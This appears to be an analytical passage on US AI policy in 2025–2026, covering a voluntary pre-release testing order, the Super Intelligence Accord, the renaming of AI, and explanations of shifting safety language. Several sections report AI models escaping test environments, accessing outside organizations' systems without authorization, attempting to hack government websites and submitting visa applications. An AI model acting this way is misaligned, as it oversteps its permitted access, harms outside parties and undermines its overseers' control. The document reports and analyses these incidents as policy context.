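Testing what a model can do covers capable models that developers could build efficiently enough to stay below the Biden threshold of 10^26 operations. But any developer could calculate in advance whether it would pass that threshold, whereas it now has to ask the government whether its model is covered. Outsiders cannot judge whether the NSA has set the new threshold sensibly or applied it evenly.

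The new arrangement gives the government more from companies that agree to take part than the Biden reporting rule did, and is closer to the AI Safety Institute's 2024 testing agreements. The main difference from those agreements is that intelligence and security agencies now lead the work, and NIST has a consulting role.

The order covers one part of AI safety, the misuse of models for cyberattacks. It does not mention discrimination. It also omits biological and chemical weapons, which were prominent in both the Biden order and the Action Plan. A model that gave excellent advice on growing a pathogen but was poor at hacking would therefore not be a covered frontier model. CAISI can still test for such dangers under its separate agreements with developers.

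The order also doesn't mention loss of control, although the cyber tests may reveal something about it. A model that can break into well-defended computers would be harder to contain if it tried to escape its operators' control, but the order does not tell anyone to find out whether a model would try. Its section on criminal law is about people who use AI to break into computers, and does not clearly cover a system that does so without instructions.

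The Congressional Research Service saw an "apparent shift in focus" from AI safety to AI security, and gave protecting AI from cyberattacks as an example of security. That example covers only part of the issue, because the benchmarks in Section 3 measure the danger a model poses to other people's computers.

### Reversal or continuity

Scientific American called the order a "fundamental shift" from the administration's hands-off approach, and NHPR reported that powerful new models had prompted the White House to "reverse course". Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, welcomed the policy but said the administration had belatedly discovered it needed to "redo something it hastily dismantled".

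Others saw much less change. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) described the order as a way to "kick the can down the road" while the White House considered actual rules. The Congressional Research Service thought the order broadly continued an approach based on voluntary evaluations and partnerships with industry. "We are NOT conducting oversight of all new models," the White House insisted on social media, warning that such "government overreach" would chill free speech and innovation. A spokeswoman, Liz Huston, said the order would "balance innovation and security" and cement America's "global dominance in AI and cybersecurity".

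The case for continuity is stronger on legal duties. The order did not require developers to do anything, and government testing had never entirely stopped. But the president's support for testing had changed. In 2025 Trump and Vance had treated caution about AI mainly as an obstacle to American leadership, and now Trump was telling three agencies to examine new models before other people could use them. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) observed that the order also omitted some of the administration's earlier priorities, including preemption of state laws and the exclusion of "woke" AI from government.

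The administration made a sharper break later in June, outside the order. Before the agencies had set up the voluntary process, the White House imposed export controls on two new Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable. It also pressed OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model at first to administration-approved partners, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026), which summarizes Politico's reporting. Saif Khan, a former Biden adviser, called the result an "opaque, almost vibes-based system". He blamed the administration's earlier dismissal of the risks, which he said had left it unprepared and without expert staff. Companies were also unhappy, and Paul Lekas of the Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group, saw a "real need for a formal process".

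Frazier and Rozenshtein had predicted something like this in May, when the order seemed dead. They argued that without a settled procedure the government would still intervene, but case by case and under pressure. The events of June support them, though signing the order did not prevent the improvised controls. Davis Wright Tremaine had raised a related worry that officials might use early access to extract concessions from developers. A company that has just seen a competitor's model blocked may not feel free to decline a voluntary review.

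### Support for the order and calls to go further

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each called the order an important step. Their approval is understandable because they could help shape a process that placed no obligations on them. However, OpenAI also published a strategy paper that day calling for mandatory pre-release testing of the most powerful models by CAISI, independent audits and protections for whistleblowers, according to The Decoder. In March 2025, the company had asked for a "purely voluntary" partnership with the government.

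Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, supported the order as a safety measure but wanted Congress to make participation compulsory. "I would go farther," he told Roll Call (2026). In September 2025 he had introduced a bill, written with the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, to create an Advanced Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program in the Energy Department. He said the bill would make "that sort of reporting and monitoring mandatory".

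The Congressional Research Service warned that the voluntary process could miss dangerous models if major developers stayed out, if officials defined covered models too narrowly, or if reviewers had too little time. A mandatory program would solve only the first of these problems. The service also warned that testing could make agencies attractive targets for hackers, because they would collect sensitive details about models and software flaws.

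From the opposite perspective, Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian research organization, called the order a step in the right direction. But he thought giving the NSA director so much discretion over which models qualify set a "dangerous precedent." An administration could "weaponize" that power against a company it was fighting, such as Anthropic. The Biden threshold was crude, but it left officials less room for favoritism because it was a published number.

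### The unpublished framework

The agencies had until August 1 to finish the voluntary framework, which sets the terms for government access. On August 3 the White House said it had met the deadline but would not disclose the contents. The order classifies the benchmarks and, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), the threshold for coverage, but it does not classify the framework itself. A White House official told Axios that being unclassified did not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

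On August 4 White House staff went through the framework with invited companies. Forlini (2026) reported in Fortune that only companies that might take part would know the details. The participants included Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia, according to an article posted by the AI Now Institute. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) explained that uninvited companies were left to guess, as were allied governments that did not know whether they could count as trusted partners.

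People briefed at the meetings described parts of the framework to Axios. During the 30-day review, developers would keep the model in a high-security environment, limit their own employees' access to it and log everyone who used it. Officials encouraged companies to submit versions as close as possible to the final product. Testing a near-final version is more informative, because later training can change what a model does, but it is also more likely to delay the launch. A model qualifies only if it has "state-of-the-art" capability and poses a national security risk, but the framework does not clearly define either criterion.

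The order applies only to closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. Excluding open models fits the Action Plan, which let developers decide whether to publish weights. The exclusion is harder to defend on security grounds, because a check before release is more useful for open models. A company can cut off access to a closed model that turns out to be dangerous, but nobody can recall an open model after people have downloaded it.

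Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that developers of open models were also largely absent from the August preview. Vance's complaint in Paris about rules that favor incumbents now applied to his own administration, which had shared the framework with some of the industry's largest companies and withheld it from most others. Smaller firms may never build a model that qualifies, but they still need to know whether they can become trusted partners, because those partners get the best defensive tools first.

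CBS News's *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported on September 10 that the White House had still not released the framework. By then a coalition of left- and right-wing groups was asking for its publication. Keeping the benchmarks secret makes sense, since an adversary could learn from them what the NSA looks for, but there is less reason to withhold the confidentiality terms or the criteria for choosing partners. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposed that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners and that federally funded research centers check the NSA's assessments, because the NSA now both sets the standard and decides which models meet it.

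The nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the framework in August under the Freedom of Information Act and sued four federal offices on September 1. The government reached an agreement with the group over the request in September, but then declined to produce key documents in a letter from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which The Information described in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Protect Democracy argued in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) that the executive branch was now choosing which companies could release their products, without any legislation. A developer can still refuse under the order's terms, but Conner (2026) also used the phrase "de facto" licensing in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, published on October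 13, when the framework was still secret.

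## The September 2026 accord and the renaming of AI

On September 29, 2026, while the framework for voluntary pre-release testing was still secret, Trump signed two more documents on AI. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the Accord), six companies pledged to put their frontier models through several layers of safety checks. Executive Order 14434 required federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence".

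Some accounts conflate the order with the Accord. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) goes straight from the order to the signatures of six technology executives, although it was the Accord that they signed.

### Models that broke into outside systems

Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes the Accord as Washington's response to the most alarming run of AI safety failures so far. In several of them, a model escaped a developer's test environment that should have been closed. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, recounts that Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet this way and then accessed other organizations' systems without authorization. Meta and OpenAI also disclosed tests in which models had reached beyond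 their test environments. In September, the government technology news site Nextgov reported that OpenAI agents had accessed data from the Census Bureau and the Securities and Exchange Commission and had tried to hack the Education Department's website.

These incidents fall under accidents and loss of control, a part of AI safety that the administration had mostly left to researchers. The June order on testing had treated hacking mainly as something people might do with a model. In Paris, Vance had compared AI to a sword that is dangerous in the wrong hands, but these incidents involved models held by the companies that made them.

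The incidents also made it harder to call loss of control a speculative risk. In 2025 the Commerce Department had told CAISI, its AI testing center, to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", and three large developers had now shown that containment can fail during tests. Such a failure is much less serious than the permanent loss of control that people who fear catastrophe have in mind.

On the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Basu wrote that the report came out while Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was giving the keynote at the company's developer conference. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed the Accord.

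### The four layers

The other signatories were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which mainly sells the chips other companies use to train their models. More than a dozen technology chief executives had met at the White House that day, so most of the companies represented did not sign. Microsoft, which had agreed in May to let CAISI test its models, did not sign either.

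Trump published the Accord on his social network, Truth Social. It has one page of text and one of signatures. According to Mascellino, companies that train and deploy frontier models should establish four layers of controls and audits:

1. Internal controls track what a model can do and how well aligned it is, both in training and in use. They cover cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and companies should also keep their models from hacking or entering technical systems "in unintended ways".
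2. An internal team checks that the controls work as intended and that the company fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors oversees this work, receives reports from the teams and the auditors, and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

Large companies handle their accounts in much the same way. Managers keep the books, internal auditors check them, an outside firm audits them, and a committee of directors hears the results. But for companies listed on American stock exchanges, the law requires the outside audit and the committee, accounting standards define a correct set of books, and a regulator inspects the auditors. The Accord has similar layers of review, but no such law, standards or regulator. Without a standard, an outside evaluator can confirm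 that a company's monitoring works as designed but can't judge whether the design is good enough. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices.

The upper layers could help with the problem the Times reported. An internal team that finds a danger may fail to persuade the executives it works for, but directors can overrule those executives. How well this works depends on how independent the directors are. Where a founder controls most of the shareholder votes, the directors owe their seats to the person they are supposed to check.

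"Alignment" is the most unexpected word in the text. Researchers use it to mean making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend, and misalignment is one of the main ways people could lose control of a system. The Action Plan had treated control only as a research topic, and the June order did not mention it. Under the Accord, companies are to monitor alignment in the models they are training and selling now. The sentence about hacking in "unintended ways" applies the same concern to the summer's incidents.

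Mascellino's list of risks does not include discrimination, so the Accord restores two of the three parts of AI safety that Kamala Harris described in 2023. These are misuse and loss of control, and the Accord covers loss of control in more detail than Harris did.

The Accord provides for more checking but less disclosure than the state laws the administration has been trying to override. California's SB 53 does not require an outside audit, though the Illinois law does. But SB 53 makes large developers disclose their safety frameworks and serious incidents. Under the Accord, the auditors report to the company's own directors, and none of the four layers includes a report to the government or the public.

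### "Morally binding"

Trump called the Accord "morally binding", compared it to a constitution and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". The comparison overstates the Accord's force, since courts enforce a constitution and the Accord creates no new regulatory requirements.

Hours before Trump published the text, Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, had suggested something firmer. In *Trump, Johnson preview a new AI self-policing pact*, Gold and Talcott (2026) report that he spoke of "consequences" for companies that fell short and of "layers of internal and external review". He also promised that Congress would keep "steady hands at the wheel". The Accord includes the layers of review, but Mascellino mentions no consequences in describing it.

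The Accord may still have some legal effect. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive their customers, and a company that publicly promised audits and then skipped them might face such a case. But the terms are loose enough that a breach would be hard to prove. Companies have firmer obligations to investors, who can sue over a misleading prospectus, which gives a company a financial reason to be frank in one. In the same week, Anthropic's leaked prospectus for a stock market listing warned that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

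The accord says it may eventually make sense to write the measures into laws or regulations but doesn't require this, and the signatories commit to the measures either way. Still, six months earlier the White House had sent Congress a framework for AI legislation with no safety duties for frontier developers, and now Trump had signed a text that raised the possibility of some.

People who welcomed the Accord disagreed about what should follow it. David Sacks, whom Basu describes as a Trump adviser, wrote on X that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for AI safety, and he credited Trump's leadership. Amodei, the industry's most prominent advocate for slowing frontier development, told reporters the Accord was only "a start". Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that Vance used the occasion to praise the administration's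 preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

In a commentary that *Media Monitor* (2026) summarized, Newsweek attacked the idea of moral force, arguing that AI cannot conceive of morality and that few people associate the word with corporate boardrooms. The first point is irrelevant because the Accord is supposed to bind the executives, not their models. The second is more serious. In the week of the signing, Anthropic had set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion, and OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from investors. With so much money at stake, even a conscientious executive may decide that delaying a release for further testing would cost too much, especially if a competitor is about to release a similar model.

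A joint pledge by several rivals eases that pressure, since each can expect the others to accept the same burdens. A law would ease it more, because it would also cover companies that did not sign and those that later change their minds. But the Accord took effect at once, while Congress had not passed any of the bills it was considering. President Biden also started with voluntary commitments, which his White House announced in July 2023. Seven AI companies agreed to measures including internal and external testing of models before release, and three months later Biden made some reporting compulsory. It is unclear whether Trump intends to follow the Accord with compulsory requirements, though his remarks about self-policing suggest that he does not.

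### Executive Order 14434

The order is titled *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*. Trump had proposed the new name the week before in a speech to the United Nations General Assembly, where he argued that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. According to Stanciuc, the White House said in its fact sheet that the old name implies that these tools merely copy human thinking. The computer scientist John McCarthy introduced the term "artificial intelligence" in a 1955 proposal for a research workshop at Dartmouth College.

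Both reasons concern how the technology sounds to the public, not what agencies do about it. Politico, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Signs Order Renaming AI to ‘Super Intelligence’* (2026), described the order as an effort to rebrand the technology "amid calls to rein in its development". The only consultation the order cites is a Truth Social poll that had no option to keep the existing name. Of more than 50,000 votes, 65 percent went to "super intelligence" and the rest to "superior intelligence".

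The law firm Wiley's alert *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026) describes the order's scope. Agencies must use "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in official correspondence, public communications, websites, reports, policy documents and other non-statutory papers, "to the maximum extent permitted by law". The order does not change the wording of existing regulations, contracts, grants or presidential actions, so the AI Action Plan keeps its name. It also does not change statutes, which only Congress can amend.

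The order does not change which technologies federal law covers. For now, it gives "Super Intelligence" the same definition that a 2020 statute gives AI, at 15 U.S.C. 9401(3): a machine-based system that can, for objectives defined by humans, make predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence real or virtual environments.

Trump gave Michael Kratsios, his science adviser, 60 days to propose a legal definition of Super Intelligence. Kratsios was also to address whether existing statutes should change and whether the president should take further action. Wiley expected the proposal to affect the statute that contains the current definition, the CHIPS and Science Act, and the laws authorizing AI work at NIST, the National Science Foundation and the Energy Department.

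The 60 days ended on November 28, and it is unclear whether Kratsios met the deadline. Lawyers who summarized the order mention a duty to submit the proposal but no duty to publish it, so he could have met the deadline without the public knowing. On November 29 Trump said that the term would be mandatory in the United States, according to *Trump Says Term 'Super Intelligence' Will Be Mandatory for Use in US* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. He can require federal agencies to use the term, but the First Amendment prevents him from imposing it on everyone else.

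### The technical meaning of superintelligence

Croxton (2026) pointed out in *'Super Intelligence'* that the new name already had a meaning. Researchers use "superintelligence" for AI that would greatly exceed the best human minds in almost every field. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* did much to spread both the term and the worry that people might be unable to control such a system.

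The order's definition has no such threshold. A spam filter predicts which messages are unwanted, and a program that flags benefit claims for review makes recommendations, so both can count as Super Intelligence, although neither can do anything else. The two meanings differ so much that "Nobody knows how to control superintelligence" can be a serious claim about future AI or a plainly false one about spam filters.

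On September 23, six days before Trump signed the order, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed creating a Department of Artificial Intelligence and banning superintelligence, which they treated as one type of AI (Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026)). In the administration's vocabulary, a ban on Super Intelligence would ban all AI. The Accord's title can mislead in the same way, and the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks, had to explain to its readers that "super intelligence" there refers broadly to AI (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, in *AISN #83*).

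Officials now have no separate official word for AI that exceeds human ability. The administration writes its term as two words and researchers usually write theirs as one, but the two sound the same. This matters most for loss of control, because much of the research on it concerns systems more capable than the people overseeing them. Federal scientists can still describe such systems at length, but they will find it harder to write an unambiguous title or budget request.

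"Superintelligence" is also an odd choice of name for calming the public. It is what people who want to slow AI down fear most, and the order applies the word to every chatbot the government uses.

### Uneven use of the new name

Federal agencies adopted the term at different speeds. Kratsios was already using it on September 23 at a UN Security Council meeting on "artificial intelligence and international security", where he argued against new international bodies that could constrain innovation. By early October, NIST had posted a notice that it was working to update its communications. The White House web page announcing the new name still had menu links labelled "AI.Gov" and "Lead the World in AI".

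The old name is still used outside the executive branch. California's SB 53 regulates "artificial intelligence", and a president's order to federal agencies cannot amend it. Trump asked Congress to put the new term into law, but the bipartisan SAFE AI Act, which emerged about two months later, uses the old one in its title.

For organizations that deal with several governments, the renaming mainly creates clerical work. In *AI by any other name?*, the lawyer Dickey advised them to prepare for two vocabularies, because federal documents may use "SI" while state laws, contracts and their own policies use "AI". The two terms will usually refer to the same systems. Wiley also warned that American documents could diverge from international technical standards. That would be at odds with the administration's wish to lead the writing of such standards, though a translation note would resolve most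 of the difficulty.

### The task force and its first directive

Within a week of the signing, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) lists Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as members. Clayton's appointment continued a shift toward security officials that began in June, when Trump put the National Security Agency in charge of deciding which models needed testing. Clayton had also chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, which enforces the rules on company audits.

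The task force's first action went beyond the Accord. By October 13 it had told AI companies to report and immediately fix any rogue behavior by their products, as Gold (2026) reported in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*. It did so because a model that Anthropic was testing had submitted visa applications, according to a State Department spokesman. Gold called the directive a rare effort by the administration to exert more power over developers.

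This is the closest the administration has come to the reporting duty that Trump abolished on his first day back in office. Biden had required developers to report their test results, whereas the task force wanted to hear about misbehavior after it happened. Biden's requirement also rested on a statute. Congress has not passed a law requiring developers to report such incidents to the federal government, so a company that ignored the directive would probably not break any law. Few companies are likely to ignore it, though, because in June the White House had used export controls to restrict two Anthropic models, which showed developers that it could hurt them in other ways.

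An informal demand like this can work quickly and spares officials a long argument over definitions. But the companies have to guess what counts as "rogue", and the public cannot tell whether officials treat every company alike. SB 53 is more precise because it defines the incidents that developers must report.

### From CAISI to CAISSI

The government's testing center also changed its name again. The AI Safety Institute had become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and by November 2026 it was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The new name puts "innovation" before "standards", reversing the earlier order. A November 8 news headline still called it the "U.S. center for AI safety", seventeen months after the government dropped "safety" from the name.

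The Associated Press reported that officials at CAISSI had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office (PBS News, *AP sources*, 2026). The AP described CAISSI as an independent division of the Commerce Department and said the arrangement had raised concerns about that independence.

These concerns are understandable because CAISSI measures what models can do, and its results could help or hurt particular companies. The White House favors some of these companies and opposes others, and the administration has been in open conflict with Anthropic. If political staff see results early or influence which tests the scientists run, outsiders will have less reason to believe a finding that one company's model is dangerous and another's is safe.

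There is a reasonable case for closer contact, however. CAISSI has never had the legal independence of a body like the Federal Reserve, and it belongs to a department whose secretary answers to the president. The White House also needs expert advice quickly when it has to react to models breaking into government websites. The informality is harder to defend, because a formal reporting line would leave a record of what the White House asked for and when. That record would also help CAISSI's scientists show that nobody had changed their results.

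### The deadlines of December 3

The Accord had set no dates. On December 3, after a meeting between the six companies and the task force, the White House published a timetable on X. It names SpaceX, another of Musk's companies, where the Accord had xAI. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the commitments:

| Deadline | What each company will do |
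|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

The dates make the Accord easier to check. By New Year's Day, anyone should be able to ask each company who its auditor is, and a refusal to answer would be informative. But the pledges are voluntary, and the companies only "aim" to hold the board meeting. They are due to hire auditors a month before their minimum standards have to be in place, so the auditors may have little to measure against at first. Each company also writes its own standards, so one with weak standards could pass its audit more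 easily than a stricter competitor.

The wording of the timetable is good evidence for the view that safety has returned to federal policy. The administration had kept the word "safety" almost entirely out of its main AI documents since January 2025, but now the White House was announcing teams to "monitor model safety". Huang, sitting beside Trump at the White House in September, had said, "Trust and innovation are not in conflict. Safety is how trust is earned." Harris had made nearly the same argument in London in 2023, and Trump's party had campaigned against it.

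Critics of self-policing can point out that Anthropic and OpenAI already had voluntary safety frameworks when their models broke into other people's systems over the summer, and that OpenAI's executives had reportedly disregarded warnings from their own staff. The Accord adds outside auditors and directors, which is a real improvement if they can stop a release, but the timetable doesn't give them that power. The government has not reserved it for itself either, so each company still makes the final decision about its own models. The timetable sets no date for the auditors to finish their work, and none of its five commitments is to publish their findings.

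## Explanations of the change in language

People who study the administration's AI documents explain its change of vocabulary in different ways:

- The deregulation explanation is that the new words announced a retreat from regulation, and that legal duties disappeared along with the old words.
- The relabeling explanation is that much of the work continued under names the administration could accept.
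- The narrowing explanation is that officials reduced safety to protection from rivals and attackers, so that harms without an enemy lost their claim to attention.

The table compares what the main documents cover, regardless of the terms they use. "Agencies" in the last column means that a document binds parts of the federal government but not private companies.

| Document | Accidents and loss of control | Misuse | Harm to rights | Binding on |
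|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biden order (October 2023) | Yes, under "safety and security" | Yes, under "safety and security" | Yes, as equity and civil rights | Large developers and agencies |
| Executive Order 14179 (January 2025) | No | By implication, as "national security" | No | Agencies |
| Vance's Paris speech (February 2025) | No | Yes, as "theft and misuse" | Free speech only, with "ideological bias" | Nobody |
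| NIST consortium agreement (March 2025) | "AI safety" removed | "AI safety" removed | "AI fairness" removed, "ideological bias" added | Members, by contract |
| M-25-21 (April 2025) | Accidents, as "high-impact AI" | Not its subject | Yes, as "high-impact AI" | Agencies |
| CAISI's task list (June 2025) | Not listed | Yes, as "demonstrable risks" | Not listed | Nobody outside government |
| Action Plan (July 2025) | Yes, as "AI control systems" and "AI Incident Response" | Yes, as "national security risks" | Deepfakes and "ideological bias" | Nobody |
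| Executive Order 14319 (July 2025) | No | No | In part, as "ideological neutrality" | Agencies, and their suppliers by contract |
| Executive Order 14365 (December 2025) | No | No | Objects to a state law on "algorithmic discrimination" | Agencies |
| Framework for Congress (March 2026) | Vaguely, as "potential concerns" | Vaguely, as "potential concerns" | Mainly protection of children | Nobody |
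| Executive Order 14409 (June 2026) | No | Cyberattacks only, as "advanced cyber capabilities" | No | Agencies |
| The Accord (September 2026) | Yes, as "alignment" | Yes, as cyber, biological and chemical dangers | No | Nobody, though "morally binding" |
| Executive Order 14434 (September 2026) | No | No | No | Agencies, in their choice of words |

Misuse appears in more of these documents than accidents, loss of control or harm to rights. None of the documents issued after the Biden order places a general duty on companies that develop AI.

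### Deregulation

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) gives the fullest version of the deregulation explanation. Abiri, a law professor at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. Abiri argues that officials and companies spread this belief because it serves their interests: companies prefer freedom to accountability, and politicians prefer simple stories.

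Abiri argues that the belief depends on three false assumptions. The first is that a lead in AI lasts, but the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months. The second is that rules greatly slow innovation. Abiri's evidence against this comes largely from research on environmental regulation, which has generally found that rules have small effects on competitiveness and sometimes encourage cleaner technology. The third is that racing without safeguards makes a country more secure. Abiri argues that it would leave the country more exposed to cyberattacks and disinformation in the near term, to biological weapons later, and eventually to systems nobody can control.

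Abiri's argument works better as a criticism of the policy than as an explanation of its language. Officials may have sincerely believed all three assumptions even if they are false, and the claim about motives is hard to prove. Some of the evidence is also weak, because a gap in test scores does not measure a lead in chips, customers or military use, and pollution rules are an imperfect guide to rules for software.

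Several other observers read the documents similarly. Stanford HAI's *Inside Trump's Ambitious AI Action Plan* (2025) described a departure toward market-driven growth and light governance, and Axios' *Trump's AI Action Plan gives AI industry lots to smile about* (2025) found that most of the plan left the industry free to proceed. Carvão (2025) saw the renaming of the AI Safety Institute as a shift in priorities from long-term risk mitigation and public accountability to innovation, speed and competitiveness. The Cato Institute, which favors limited government, describes a "lighter" approach and adds that Trump has made similar claims about rules for self-driving vehicles, infrastructure and nuclear power. If so, the language of "barriers" may reflect a general view of regulation more than any judgment about AI.

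The best evidence for this explanation is that Trump revoked the reporting duty in Biden's order the same week he made dominance the national goal. M-25-21 is also good evidence, because in it the budget office removed the word "equity" from its definition of risk and dropped the duty to test for demographic disparities.

The events of 2026 fit the deregulation explanation worst. Klare (2026) concluded in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* that the administration had first given companies a relatively free hand and then, with two directives in June, taken a "more cautious, custodial stance". In October the administration's task force went further and told developers to report rogue behavior by their models. Companies still had no new legal duty, which is consistent with deregulation. But an administration that wanted only to leave the industry alone would probably not have asked for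 the reports, or proposed stricter screening of synthetic DNA a year earlier.

Much of the older guidance also survived. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) notes that NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework predates the Biden order and remained in effect after the order's revocation. Regulators of medicine, consumer finance and health care have also continued to issue their own AI guidance.

### Relabeling

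In May 2025, *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* found "a significant degree of continuity" in American AI policy and said the main change was in framing, as officials avoided the word "safety". One of its examples of continuity is semiconductor export controls, which began under Trump in 2020. The Biden administration expanded them four times, and the second Trump administration signaled that it would simplify them rather than end them. Another example is the survival of the AI Safety Institute, which the administration renamed in June 2025.

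Some security specialists expected little to change. Axios' *Untangling safety from AI security is tough, experts say* (2025) reported that researchers and ethical hackers had already made safety concerns part of their security testing, and that this work was unlikely to slow down. Chris Sestito, chief executive of the AI security company HiddenLayer, told Axios that little would change because everything done so far had been "largely ineffective anyway". He also worried that people would come to see AI safety as a dispute about censorship, when it includes work like keeping nuclear secrets out of models.

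*Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a November 2025 Center for a New American Security report by Egan, Michaels and Withers, shows how relabeling works in practice. It accepts the administration's goal in its subtitle, "Managing AI Risks to Drive American Leadership". It argues that managing risk protects American leadership because a disaster could set the industry back for decades, as the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl did for nuclear power. Its list of national security risks includes loss of control. It recommends making CAISI the lead agency on AI risks, protecting whistleblowers, and planning now for mandatory testing and information sharing in case voluntary arrangements fail.

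That is close to what many AI safety advocates wanted, phrased in terms a Trump official could repeat. Egan and her colleagues could quote Trump himself, who said when he launched the Action Plan, "We want to have rules, but they have to be smart."

The relabeling explanation fits CAISI best, because CAISI kept its predecessor's company agreements, budget and tests. It also fits the June 2026 memorandum for military and intelligence agencies, NSPM-11, which requires "steerable" and "controllable" systems without using the word "safety".

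The explanation that existing policies were merely renamed fits discrimination least well. Tests for "ideological bias" look for political slant and do not replace the demographic tests that M-24-10 required. The reporting requirement for developers also has no renamed equivalent, unless the task force's informal demand 21 months later counts as one.

### Narrowing and securitization

The Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025), published the day Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute, warned of a "potentially dangerous narrowing of focus". It explained that safety covers harm in general, whereas security often implies an adversary. In its example, people speak of aviation safety when a plane might be faulty and of airport security when someone might attack.

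Many languages use one word for both safety and security. Chinese uses *anquan*, and *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (2026) proposes separate translations because engineers working on cars, medical devices and AI need to tell the two apart. In English, an agency that drops "safety" but keeps "security" can still describe the theft of a model as a security problem, but it has no obvious word for the problem with a faulty tenant-screening program.

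Securitization theory, which Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), offers one explanation of why the choice of word might matter politically. They treat security as a status that people give to an issue by how they speak about it. A leader or institution presents something as a threat to the survival of a thing people value (the "referent object") and asks for urgent measures outside normal politics. The attempt succeeds if the audience accepts the claim, whether or not the threat is real. The leader can then do what would otherwise meet resistance, such as acting in secret or setting aside ordinary rules. *High vs. Low AGI* (2025), which applies the theory to commercial AI, stresses that legislatures, the public or other stakeholders must accept the threat before they will tolerate an extraordinary response.

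Desecuritization is the reverse process. Politicians take an issue out of emergency mode and return it to ordinary bargaining, where people can weigh it against other things they want.

The administration's language in 2025 securitized AI in some respects and desecuritized it in others. It treated American leadership as the thing to protect and China as the threat, and asked for unusual measures such as a ban on enforcing most state AI laws. The Senate, part of the audience for this argument, rejected that ban. At the same time, Vance desecuritized the dangers of the models themselves by treating caution as a drawback to weigh against the benefits of building, without denying the dangers.

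*The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) helps to describe the language used before the change. The study collected 25 American texts from government bodies, technical organizations and the press, running to 2024. It marked passages with 30 thematic codes, such as "risk", "adversary" and "militarization", then counted the codes and recorded which ones appeared together. Some texts named an enemy and called for urgent action. Others described possible future harms and proposed precautions, which the study treats as a milder, risk-based form of securitization.

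The Biden order was mostly of the milder kind. "Risk" made up 42 percent of its codes and "regulation" 20 percent, compared with 1.6 percent for "militarization". In a 2019 report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a body that advised the president and Congress, "militarization" made up almost 11 percent and "regulation" 3 percent, and the report mentioned China 696 times. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells noticed that texts about threats came mostly from Trump's first term and texts about risks from Biden's, but they considered this inconclusive because they had too few documents. They also observed that Biden's reporting requirement could have belonged to normal politics, since drug makers and airlines follow similar rules.

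Leicht's *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation* uses a different measure, under which AI becomes more securitized whenever decisions about it move from civilian and commercial circles to the national security establishment. By that standard, little changed in January 2025, because the AI Safety Institute stayed in the Commerce Department. Much more changed in June 2026, when Trump gave the National Security Agency the power to decide which models needed testing. The White House also kept the testing framework secret, as securitization theory would predict. The title of Fudan University's *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026), a Chinese analysis of the June directives, describes the same sequence.

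CAISI's task list best supports the narrowing explanation, because every example of a "demonstrable" risk on it involves an attacker. The June 2026 order is narrower still, but the explanation does not account for all of the order's omissions, since it does not mention biological weapons, which also involve an attacker.

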